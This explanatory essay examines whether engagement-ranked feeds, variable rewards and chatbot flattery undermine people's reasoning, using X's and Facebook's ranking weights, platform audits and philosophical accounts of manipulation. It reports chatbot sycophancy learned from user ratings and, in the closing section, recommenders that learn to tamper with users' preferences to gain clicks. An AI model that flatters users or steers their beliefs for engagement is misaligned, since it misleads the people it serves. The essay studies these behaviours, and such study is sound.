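# Engagement Algorithms, Variable Rewards and Flattery: How Far They Undermine People's Reasoning

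## How attention is sold, and what undermining reasoning would mean

The companies that make social media feeds, video games and chatbots compete for people's time by tuning their products to hold attention or win approval. A feed can show users the posts they are most likely to click on or watch first. A game or an app can give rewards at unpredictable moments. A chatbot can tell users what they like to hear. Critics argue that these techniques not only take up people's time but also leave them with worse beliefs and judgement than they would otherwise have. Testing this claim takes some care because judgement is harder to measure than time spent.

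### Why attention has a price

The attention economy is the trade in which companies compete for people's attention and turn it into income. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in a 1971 essay on how organisations should handle information that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a blog post, reprints long passages of the essay. Simon explains the remark by comparing information to his neighbours' pair of rabbits, which had multiplied. More rabbits leave less lettuce to go round, and information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The more information there is, the more it matters how people ration their attention.

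Simon also pointed out that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He asked his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Counted this way, a $4 paper that takes an hour to read costs $34 to someone who values an hour at $30, while a free app costs its user only the value of the time spent on it.

Simon's remedy was to filter information. He argued that a good information system takes in more than it passes on, so that a manager spends less time receiving information. A modern feed is also a filter, since it picks a few posts out of an enormous number. But while Simon's manager pays for the system and gains when it saves time, the user of a free feed pays nothing, and the company usually earns more when that user stays longer.

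Social media companies try to hold people's attention mainly because they sell advertising. Advertisers pay for chances to show an ad, and each extra minute someone spends in an app creates more of those chances. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $201.0 billion in 2025, of which $196.2 billion, about 98%, came from advertising. The marketing research firm WARC expects social media advertising to grow by 21.3% in 2026 to $394.6 billion, about 29% of a $1.34 trillion advertising market, while television advertising grows by 1.2% (Rijo, 2026).

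Meta's advertising income grew 27% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, because it showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each (Meta, 2026). The number of people using its apps on a given day rose only 3%, to 3.60 billion, so the average daily user saw roughly a tenth more ads. Longer visits or more ads per minute could explain that rise, and the published figures do not separate the two. Meta tells investors that its results depend on its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels". It also warns them that it puts growth, engagement and user experience ahead of short-term financial results, which suggests that it sees engagement as a long-term asset and will sometimes give up immediate income to protect it.

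A subscriber, by contrast, pays the same fee for one hour a month as for fifty, so an extra hour earns the company nothing directly. With a chatbot, the extra hour costs the company money, because every answer uses computing power. But people cancel subscriptions they have stopped using, so the company gains when users keep coming back and are pleased with each visit.

Many games cost nothing to install and sell extra lives, costumes or chances at a random prize. Players buy these things mostly while they are playing, so a game that brings people back every day has more opportunities to sell. This doesn't make harm inevitable, because a company can also bring people back by being useful.

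### The three techniques

Engagement-based ranking uses a model to predict how a particular user will engage with each candidate post, combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Engagement means recorded actions: clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP, observes that the prediction covers anything a person will react to, "whether it's something you like, or that riles you". Someone who looks at a photo of a badly parked car for twenty seconds may see more bad parking the next day without having asked for it. Experiments usually compare this ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

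A café card that gives every tenth coffee free rewards customers on a fixed schedule. On a variable-ratio schedule, rewards come after an unpredictable number of actions, as on a slot machine. For example, someone refreshing an app might find nothing new four times, then a message from an old friend on the fifth. Likes fit the definition only loosely, since they accumulate over time whether or not the user keeps checking. Quynh Hoang, a University of Leicester lecturer quoted by eNCA, says that such unpredictability acts on the brain's dopamine system and produces "a compulsive cycle of seeking and anticipation". That is a claim about reward learning, which means doing an action more or less often because of the rewards it brought before, and it could be true of a person whose beliefs never change.

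Flattery is praise or agreement that someone offers because it pleases, whether or not it is deserved or true. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot does it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to leave a steady job and open a candle shop, and it replies that the idea is bold and well thought out. The praise might be right, but it is still flattery if he would have got the same praise for a bad plan. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. If developers train a chatbot partly on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will make the chatbot agree with users more.

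### Four things a study may measure

People arguing about these techniques tend to mix up four outcomes. The first is time and behaviour, such as minutes in the app, return visits, posts and purchases. The second is what people see, such as how much of a feed is political, angry or false. The third is what they believe, which here includes their opinions and their feelings about other groups. The fourth is how well they reason.

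The eNCA explainer touches on the first three but includes no test of reasoning. Its example for time is a phone break that turns into an hour of scrolling. As evidence about what people see, it cites the men's health charity Movember, which found that social media led young men from harmless posts about sport and working out to violent, extreme material, whether they wanted it or not. It also quotes Steven Roberts of Monash University on a survey of more than 2,600 Australian teachers, 70% of whom had at least occasionally noticed the effect of misogynist influencers on their students' attitudes and behaviour. The survey comes closer to measuring belief, but it relies on what teachers noticed and has no comparison group of students who used a different feed.

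Each outcome can change without the others changing. A user may see twice as many false posts and believe none of them. A chatbot may make someone surer of an opinion without increasing the time they spend with it. Time spent is also ambiguous, because an hour of scrolling may be a lapse of self-control or a deliberate choice. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, which eNCA also cites, only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could.

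The public dispute has mostly been about time spent on these products and the welfare of young people. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta has settled with a group of US state attorneys general over youth safety and will pay about $18 billion over a decade, depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. Whether feeds, games and chatbots damage reasoning is a separate question, and researchers disagree about it partly because they measure different outcomes. They also disagree about how much they can learn about years of use from an experiment lasting a few weeks, and the companies hold most of the data that would help answer this.

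### When a change of mind is a failure of reasoning

Suppose a woman believes her tap water is safe. Then her feed shows her the water company's own test results, with lead above the legal limit. She checks that the results cover her street and changes her mind.

Now suppose she sees thirty posts in a week saying that the water is poisoned, but no test results. Each post has thousands of likes, and all of them are copied from one account that gives no source. She changes her mind this time too, and is quite certain of her new view.

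An interviewer who asked her "Is your water safe?" before and after would record the same shift in both cases. She might also be right in both, since the water might be contaminated. The cases differ in how her belief is connected to the evidence. Thirty neighbours who had each tested their own taps would give her good reason to worry, but thirty copies of one post are no more evidence than the post itself. If the company retested and traced the lead reading to a laboratory error, she would probably change her mind back in the first case. In the second, the retest wouldn't correct her belief, because the belief didn't come from a test.

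Undermining someone's reasoning means making their beliefs less accurate, their confidence less justified, or their judgement less responsive to evidence. Each kind of damage needs its own test.

Accuracy is the simplest to score. Researchers often use truth discernment, which is the rate at which a person accepts or shares true claims minus the rate for false ones. Someone who accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 40 points. If a month of warnings about fake news lowers those figures to 50% and 10%, the person accepts far fewer false headlines, but their discernment is still 40 points because they have become more suspicious of all headlines without getting better at telling true from false.

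Confidence is justified when it matches the strength of a person's reasons. Across many questions, people who say they are 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten. This test matters most for flattery. The man with the candle shop already believed in his plan, so the praise may not change what he believes but may make him far more certain than his knowledge of the candle trade justifies.

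Testing the response to evidence means giving people something new and seeing how their beliefs change. Good evidence should change their beliefs in the right direction and by a sensible amount, while things that are not evidence, such as a compliment, should have no effect. Simon learned a practical rule of this kind from his father, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The rule gives people time to find the flaw in a fast talker's argument, which tends to become clear the next day. Simon, writing before sales pitches could be automatically tailored to each customer, thought common sense of this sort protected most people from the worst of their information environment.

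Some outcomes that researchers measure do not show whether people's reasoning has been undermined. Affective polarization, for example, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It may rise because people have been misled about their opponents, or because they have learned something true and unflattering about them. Philosophers who write about manipulation try to draw a similar distinction when they ask whether an influence engages a person's judgement or bypasses it.

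### How to read an effect size

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 2,000 people who use a ranked feed and randomly assign half to keep it and half to switch to a chronological feed for a month. At the end, everyone judges whether 20 headlines are true or false. The ranked-feed group gets 60% right on average, and the chronological-feed group gets 62%.

The effect is 2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 3.3%, because 2 is 3.3% of 60. A writer who wants the effect to look bigger can quote the relative figure.

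Two points on a headline quiz are hard to compare with half a point on a seven-point scale of political feeling, so researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far people typically fall from the average. If quiz scores have an SD of 20 points, the two-point effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 SD. If 1,000 people were lined up by score and the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD would move the person in the middle past about 40 others. By the usual convention in psychology, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium, though a small effect can still matter if it reaches billions of people or builds up over years. Researchers cannot tell from a one-month study whether an effect builds up over years.

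Suppose also that half of the people assigned to the chronological feed disliked it and switched back on the first day. The 2 points are an average over everyone assigned to that feed, including those who switched back, which is called the intention-to-treat effect. Researchers include the people who switched back because they may differ from those who stayed, and leaving them out would undermine the fair comparison that random assignment provides. If the assignment had no effect on those who switched back, the people who stayed gained 4 points on average, or 0.2 SD.

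Chance also affects the measured difference. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that are plausible given the data) runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. With 100 in each group, the same 2-point difference would have an interval from about −3.5 to 7.5, which includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant effect. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

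An average effect also doesn't show how many people changed. An effect of 0.1 SD could mean that everybody improved slightly, or that one person in twenty improved by 2 SD and nobody else changed. Studies of broadcasting and campaigning often use the persuasion rate instead, which is the share of people not already convinced who change their view or behaviour because a message reached them.

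## What engagement ranking is built to select, and what it selects

In March 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish the formula that orders its feed. Now called X, it has since released far more of its code. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the feed's design a standard one of the kind most major platforms use, so understanding X's feed gives a fair idea of how the others work. It is harder to find out what such a feed shows people. The evidence comes partly from internal company documents and partly from audits, in which researchers collect real feeds, or send automated accounts to use a platform, and compare what the ranking picked with what people would otherwise have seen.

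### From millions of posts to one screen

X (2026) documents how its "For You" feed works. When someone opens the app, the system looks up which accounts they follow and what they have recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts, both recent ones from followed accounts and others from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, a model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, and adds up the results. A high total means the post resembles things the user has engaged with before.

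Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words. They also remove posts older than 48 hours, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the code that X released in August 2026.

For every post that remains, a larger model, which shares its design with the chatbot Grok, predicts how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo and lingering over the post, as well as blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

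score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In the August settings, a post from an account the user doesn't follow then keeps three quarters of its score, and further posts by the same author lose points so that no single author fills the screen. The highest-scoring posts go into the feed after a final check for spam and violent material.

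Whatever the user does next goes into their history, which the model uses for its next predictions, so replying to a post about cyclists tonight will probably bring more such posts tomorrow. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relies on the model to infer from past behaviour what is relevant to each person.

None of the fifteen predictions is about whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad an hour later to have read it. The closest is the predicted chance that the user will click "not interested".

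### Three posts, ranked by hand

Suppose three posts have passed the filters. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are those Antipov lists from the August release: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and −43.2 for "not interested". The example leaves out the other actions.

| Post | Like | Reply | Repost | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A columnist demands a ban on cyclists | 4% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.244 |
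| A friend shows off her new puppy | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.138 |
| A bus company announces new times | 6% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.078 |

The columnist's score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.002 = 0.244. The largest term is the 0.3 for replies. The columnist ranks above the puppy even though the user is five times as likely to like the puppy and four times as likely to dismiss the columnist as uninteresting. If the user doesn't follow the columnist, his score drops by a quarter to 0.183, and he still ranks first.

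X's weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, so a reply weight ten times the like weight doesn't mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes. After the August release, many people made this mistake with reports. They divided the report weight of −234 by the like weight of 0.5 and announced that a single report wipes out 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. On average, the chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, so without a very large weight, reports would have almost no effect on the ranking.

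The same is true of replies, to a lesser extent. People reply to posts much less often than they like them, so part of the higher weight only makes up for rarity. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an English guide to the release, suggests that effort may matter too, since a like takes one tap. The weight makes a difference for posts that are unusually likely to get a reply, such as the columnist's. The formula gives a reply that congratulates the author the same weight as one that insults them.

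### How X's weights have changed

According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, the first version of the 2023 formula counted a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. If the poster answered the reply, that was worth 75 retweets. Twitter soon revised the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a reply at 13.5 and a like still at 0.5. Counting only likes, replies and reposts, the columnist outscores the puppy by 3.4 to 1 under the revised 2023 weights and by 2.1 to 1 under those of August 2026.

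That doesn't mean he would reach 3.4 times as many people. Narayanan pointed out that a score only ranks posts, and its effect on reach depends on how users respond and what the models learn from the response. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula seemed to leave out passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. He argued that a feed optimized for pauses will promote trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. However, X's 2026 list of predictions does include pauses.

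The 2023 release lacked the trained models and the data behind them, so outsiders could not rerun the ranking to see why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. Elon Musk, the company's owner, promised to keep the code up to date, but when new code appeared in January 2026, Social Media Today noted that X had not done so. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, because nobody outside X could tell what role Grok played in the algorithm. X added a small trained model in May and the working weights in August, along with the code it uses to train the full system. But the data it supplied for experiments is artificial, so researchers still can't reconstruct what a real user saw on a given day.

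X keeps changing the weights. Mick, a user who reads each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 a like was worth 0.708, a reply between two people who follow each other 20, and "not interested" −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies. Its description of the label reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." If the columnist's post got this label, its score under the August weights would fall from 0.244 to −0.056, and it would rank below the bus times. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was already in force, because X had kept one of the switches out of the public code.

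### What Facebook knew about its own formula

Facebook's weights became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and others reported on them in 2021.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that get friends and relatives talking. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The documents the Journal obtained show that the company was also worried because comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017. Under the new scheme a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with extra credit for exchanges between people who were close. A post expected to draw ten substantial comments therefore scored the same as one expected to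 draw 300 likes.

Facebook's own researchers soon found that misinformation and violent or abusive material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them into attacking their opponents more. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have other reasons to go negative, particularly before elections. But if the team was right, the formula had changed what people wrote as well as what they saw. Users who switched to a chronological feed would still have seen those posts, so an audit comparing two feeds on the same platform could not detect this effect.

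Facebook boosted posts that were likely to be reshared many times. In 2020 it stopped doing this for posts about politics and health. Staff proposed ending the boost for other subjects too, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to if it would seriously reduce meaningful social interactions, which the company was by then tracking as a target.

Facebook's changes to the weight of an emoji reaction came closer to a test. The company had at first counted an angry face as five likes, and its data scientists found in 2019 that posts attracting angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. It cut the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents the Post described, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is evidence that one weight affected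 what people saw, and it suggests that Facebook had been promoting anger without gaining activity from it.

### The Los Angeles trial

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health by designing their services to be addictive. She said she had become addicted to them as a child. The award was $6 million, according to the title of Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

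Internal documents were central to her case. Reporters at the trial described emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise the time people spent by double-digit percentages. Her lawyers also quoted a message in which a Meta employee likened Instagram to a drug and the staff to pushers. Zuckerberg testified that the company used to have targets for time spent but had since changed its approach.

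In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July and YouTube did the same within a week, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

These documents are good evidence of aims. A target for time spent shows that managers wanted more of people's time, and a memo about reshares shows that they had heard about the harm. The documents are much weaker evidence of what happened to users. The employee who wrote about drugs may have been joking, and even if she meant it, she was giving an opinion. A target can be missed, or met because the product got better. The jury did have to decide about an effect, but it considered harm to one person's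 health rather than her judgement, and it applied the civil standard of more likely than not.

### An audit of anger on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two feeds that Twitter users can choose between. They recruited about 800 users in February 2023, shortly before the company published its code. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmically ranked feed and the first ten from their chronological feed. Participants then read the tweets and reported how angry the author seemed, whether the tweet attacked the other political side, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

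Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% showed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Readers said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about their political opponents. Both sets of tweets came from the same person's account at the same moment, so differences between people can't explain these results.

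The algorithm made the feed angrier, although half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were already angry. Someone who read 20 political tweets a day would have seen about two more angry ones a day in the ranked feed.

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but not its political picks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by what participants said they wanted, angry and hostile tweets became less common. Pandey and Milli, writing about the same study, explain that this happened largely because tweets from the reader's political opponents moved down the list. Ranking this way could leave people hearing only from their own side, or the result could reflect a limit of the test. Each person's pool had only twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, and it may have held no polite tweets from the other side.

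The gap between the political tweets people read and those they say they want might show that engagement is a poor measure of what they want, or that people describe themselves to researchers as more high-minded than they are. The study can't settle this. Theorists have tried to work out what a platform could infer when a person's clicks and stated wishes conflict.

### An audit of values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for a similar gap between users' values and the values the algorithm amplifies. They studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected both their "For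 You" feed and their feed of followed accounts. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and checked which values the algorithm amplified.

The posts from followed accounts matched people's values reasonably well. But the paper found "an overall negative correlation" between a user's values and those in the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote, as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

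Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) attributes the finding to people engaging more with content they disagree with. The researchers' own account, in an article that Stuff republished, is narrower. Most engagement consists of likes, and people mostly like posts that fit their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from these replies than from all the likes. The columnist in the worked example wins for the same reason.

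This explanation fits the weights that Twitter published in 2023, and Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports it. He responded to the study by saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of what he called ragebait, and that staff had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said that X changed the system in the summer of 2026 to give predicted replies to a friend's post fifteen times the weight, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the 2024 data come from a feed that has since changed.

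Still, the study was observational, so it didn't compare users with different reply weights. At least part of the result may also have another explanation. The algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. On average, conservatives value the first set more and liberals the second. A feed that showed everybody the same conservative posts would therefore suit Democrats badly even if their replies had no effect on it. Ziv Epstein, the lead researcher, told 404 Media that X might contain more right-wing content, and declined to guess which explanation was right.

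In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group re-sorted X feeds directly by what users said they valued. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, so they put any two posts in the same order only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

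Clashes of values are not always harmful. A person who never sees a post she disagrees with has fewer chances to find out that she is wrong, and Epstein himself called a feed made up only of agreeable values "a very scary and dark reality". Reply-driven ranking is a problem because it selects posts for how likely they are to provoke a reply. A careful argument from the other side might provoke one, but so might an insult, which takes less time to write.

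### What YouTube adds to people's own choices

Twitter and X users can switch to a chronological feed, which researchers can compare with the ranked one. The effect of YouTube's recommendations is harder to measure. If someone watches many extreme political videos, their viewing record doesn't show whether the recommendations led them there or they went looking. Researchers have also used bots that click on whatever YouTube recommends, but a bot that ends up among extreme videos proves little unless we know what a similar viewer would have watched if they had ignored the recommendations.

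One team of researchers made the missing comparison using what they called "counterfactual bots". They had several bots watch the videos in a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube would build the same profile of each bot. One bot then kept watching what the person had watched next, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar or picking one at random from the homepage. Any difference between the bots from then on reflected the gap between the person's own choices and YouTube's recommendations.

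On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The difference was greatest for people who had watched the most partisan material. In another test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 videos, the sidebar stopped recommending partisan ones, while the homepage adjusted more slowly. During the study period, then, heavy viewers of partisan videos were mostly following their own taste, and the recommender steered them towards more moderate videos.

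This is the best evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes ordinary viewers toward extreme videos, but it doesn't rule out harm. A bot that picks at random from a list of recommendations doesn't behave like a person who looks for the most outrageous title, and that person can only pick the title if YouTube recommends it. The study also measured how partisan the videos were, not how angry or accurate they were. A recommender could replace a partisan video with a moderate one that is just as misleading.

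The result doesn't contradict the audits of Twitter and X, which found that ranking made feeds angrier and less in line with users' values. The YouTube experiment measured neither effect. The platforms also differ, because people on X reply to each other in public, whereas most of what YouTube can learn about viewers comes from what they watch, and they can object to a video without watching all of it.

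### From a changed feed to a changed mind

Suppose a Democrat on Twitter in 2023 had a ranked feed that raised the share of political tweets attacking the other side from 38% to 46%. If she took her feed as a fair sample of what people say about politics, the ranking would lead her to overestimate the share of attacks by eight percentage points, relative to the accounts she had chosen to follow. But she might know that the app favours angry posts and allow for it. None of these audits asked participants to estimate that share.

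The replies on X are just as hard to interpret. Someone who writes an angry reply to a post has presumably not been persuaded by it. She may become surer of her own view, with or without good reason, or she may check the claim in order to refute it and find that it was true. A record of which posts she saw and answered would look the same in each case. Participants in the 2023 audit reported feeling worse about their opponents just after reading, but they reported this for each tweet separately, so we can't tell whether the feeling lasted or led to a settled belief.

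Researchers have to change a ranked feed for some people at random and question everyone afterwards to learn how it affects opinions, because exposure data alone cannot show this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this on X for seven weeks in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* and found that the algorithm shifted political opinion.

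## Theoretical arguments that these techniques mislead judgement

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued that feeds and chatbots can mislead people. The philosophers ask what makes an influence manipulative, and the computer scientists work out what follows from small mathematical models of a user and a platform. Such a model can show that a harm is possible and which assumptions it depends on, but experiments are needed to find out whether real users suffer it.

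### Is an endless feed manipulative?

Suppose Nadia opens an app at ten in the evening to see whether her sister has replied. The feed loads more posts whenever she gets near the bottom, so she never reaches an end, and she is still scrolling at eleven. The designers removed the page breaks because people stayed longer without them.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion offers a person reasons to consider, coercion takes away her other options, and she usually knows when either is happening. A manipulator intentionally influences her in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover, by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. Lying to her counts, and so does secretly playing on her guilt or habits. Nutrition labels are not manipulative on this account, but a cafeteria that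 puts healthy food at eye level may be. Susser and colleagues think manipulation always does some harm, because it leads people to act for reasons that are not their own, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

Nadia's feed is a hard case for this account. She can see that it has no end, and she may have read that the design keeps people scrolling. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it, so an influence she knows about in general could still be hidden from her while she scrolls. But they also hold that once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide. If Nadia thought about the missing page breaks every night and scrolled until eleven anyway, the feed would no longer be manipulating her on this account, even though it affected her as much as before.

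The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows a case in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another case, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her and offers her alcohol, openly hoping she will relapse. Both men seem to be manipulating someone without hiding it.

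Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. He later renamed this "indifference". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" suggested someone lazy, while many manipulators plan with great care. He gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to make anyone believe it, but they aren't trying to inform anyone either.

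On this view, the feed manipulates Nadia whether or not she knows how it works. The designers chose it to keep her on the app longer, and it does nothing to help her judge whether the next post is worth reading. The view is also easier to apply to software, which may have no intentions. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a Cardiff University blog post, argues that a recommender system's influence isn't accidental even if nobody intends it, because it follows from what the system optimises for. The drawback is that indifference is very common. A novelist who ends every chapter on a cliffhanger isn't giving readers reasons to stay up late, and few people would say the novel had damaged their judgement.

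James Williams, who worked at Google before he turned to philosophy, argues in *The Citizen is the Product* (2018) that when people give their attention to something, they give up everything else they could have done, as Nadia did with her hour. He distinguishes three kinds of attention. The "spotlight" is attention to the task at hand, which Nadia loses when she forgets to answer her sister. The "starlight" is the ability to act on longer-term goals, which she loses if she scrolls most nights and gives up the evening course she cared about. The "daylight" is the capacity to reflect and reason, which people need in order to choose their goals. Williams thinks the attention economy also threatens democracy, since a democratic government gets its authority from the will of its citizens.

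Of Williams's three lights, only the loss of daylight would undermine Nadia's reasoning in the sense that matters here, and a wasted hour isn't evidence of that loss. Williams presents the lights as a way to explore the problem and makes no scientific claim for them. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, makes a similar objection to their claim about autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions. It argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether online manipulation reduces autonomy.

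### A user with two selves

In *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams writes that digital technologies "privilege our impulses over our intentions". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

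In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user reads posts one at a time. Her reflective self gets value from them until it has had enough. Her impulsive self reacts faster, and whenever a post appeals to it, she goes on to the next post without deciding whether to stay. The content's "moreishness" is the probability that a post appeals to her impulsive self in this way.

Suppose each post takes a minute, and a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 point to her. A post she wants is worth 1.5 points, so she gains 0.5 by reading it. After each post there is a 90% chance that she still wants another, which gives her 10 wanted posts on average. Any posts after that are worth nothing to her and cost her a minute each. If the moreishness is p, she reads p/(1 − p) unwanted posts on average, so:

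posts read = 10 + p/(1 − p)

value to her = 10 × 0.5 − p/(1 − p)

| Moreishness | Posts read | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

At 90% she would read 19 posts and lose 4 points, and because she can foresee this, she stays away. If a platform gradually made its posts harder to stop reading, her sessions would grow from 10 posts to 15, at which point they would be worth nothing to her. If it went any further, she would suddenly leave.

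If the platform had instead improved its posts so that she wanted 14 of them and none were moreish, she would again read 14 posts but gain 7 points rather than 1. Her sessions would be the same length in both cases, so the platform can't use session length to distinguish them.

Longer sessions are not always bad in this model, even when moreishness causes them. Posts that are harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, in which case moreishness helps the user up to a point and hurts her beyond it. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when nothing is moreish. For example, a platform that maximises it may favour a long series of instructional videos over one short video that would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms find out which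 situation they are in by asking people how long they had wanted to stay.

The result depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. If the unwanted posts gave her a point's worth of pleasure each, reading them would leave her no worse off. Experiments that measure self-control would have to test whether people scroll more than they want to. The model also assumes that the user knows how long a visit will last, which protects her from serious loss. Someone who underestimated the feed's moreishness could keep coming back and lose 4 points each time. The user has no beliefs about the world in this model, so it can't show that a feed makes people's beliefs less accurate.

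### Systems that could learn to change their users

The user's tastes in that model stay the same however long she reads. Other researchers have asked whether a recommender system could increase engagement by changing users' tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes recommendations it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

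In one simulation, a simple recommender used reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour those that earned the most clicks over time. It showed each simulated user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%.

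At the starting rate, this user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing articles. If seeing ten right-wing articles first raised that rate to 75%, the user would click on only one of those ten but on 15 of the 20 left-wing articles that followed, for a total of 16.

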